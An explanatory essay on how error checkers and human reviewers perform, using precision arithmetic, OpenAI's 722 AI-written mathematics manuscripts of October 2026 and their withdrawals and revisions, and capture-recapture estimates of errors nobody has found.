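Suppose again that 100 of the 10,000 statements in a reference work are faulty, and that a checker has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 80 faulty statements and 495 sound ones, or 575 in all, so its precision is about 14%. To reach 50% precision with the same hit rate, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

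Although only about 14% of the statements it flags are faulty, compared with 1% of all statements, the checker still saves a lot of reading. A person who reviews only the flagged statements reads 575 instead of 10,000. The 9,425 unflagged statements still contain 20 faults, but that is only about 0.2% of them.

Reviewing the flags is slow and can introduce new faults. At ten minutes per flag it takes 96 hours, 82 of them spent on sound statements. Suppose the reviewer fixes 70% of the real faults but also wrongly "corrects" 5% of the sound statements that the checker flagged. She removes 56 faults and introduces about 25, so the document still has 69. If she wrongly corrects 15% of the sound statements instead, she introduces about 74 faults, and the document ends up with more faults than it had before the review. A reviewer who loses patience and dismisses every flag introduces no faults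 but fixes none either.

Running the checker again and combining the flags makes the reviewer's work harder. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible issues per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. Ten runs produce about 100 issues, and if the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that the critical one isn't among them.

A program that rechecks the flags can reduce the number left to review. If it has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the original checker, and its mistakes are independent, it keeps 64 of the 80 real faults and about 25 of the 495 false alarms. Precision rises to 72%, while the overall hit rate falls to 64%. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 for both the original check and the recheck, so the recheck may have repeated some of the original mistakes.

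### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

In October 2026, human review became the bottleneck for a large body of new mathematics. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October the company published the results it considered significant. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results.

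About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For those results, a mathematician needs to check only the translation of the claim into Lean. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that results without a formal proof may contain errors. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

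On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, but Fakti.bg relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

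Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure is a poor estimate of how many contain errors, because nobody could have checked all the others in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

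Poor writing makes outside checking harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also consulted GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". That verdict is a reason to look closely at the result but doesn't refute it, since language models also reject valid proofs.

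If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 of those results have no formal proof. Jayaram and colleagues note that checking a dense proof line by line can take a reviewer days. At three days each, checking all 216 results would take about 650 working days, and each one needs a specialist in its field.

### Errors that nobody has found

Counts of known errors leave out errors that nobody has found. Before the 2026 audits, a count of the known faults in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified would have made both benchmarks seem much more reliable than they were.

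The figures from Bianchi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what their checker missed. If 83.2% of the 4.66 flags per paper are correct, the checker finds about 3.9 real mistakes in each. If it finds 60% of all mistakes, the average paper has about

$$\frac{4.66 \times 0.832}{0.60} \approx 6.5.$$

This assumes that planted mistakes are as easy to find as natural ones. If natural mistakes are harder to find, the true number is higher.

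Published errors also can't show what share of errors reviewers miss. When reviewers catch an error, the authors correct it before publication or the paper never appears, so the error isn't in the published record. The same 6.5 mistakes per paper could remain whether reviewers had caught most of the original mistakes or hardly any.

Two independent reviews of the same text give a better estimate. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and another finds 20, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found a third of the errors on the first reviewer's list. If she also found a third of all the errors, the text has about 60. Together the two have found 40, so about 20 remain.

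This estimate is usually too low because both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. If the text gives the wrong birth date for Ilse Brandner and neither reviewer has seen the register, neither will find the error, and the estimate does not account for it.
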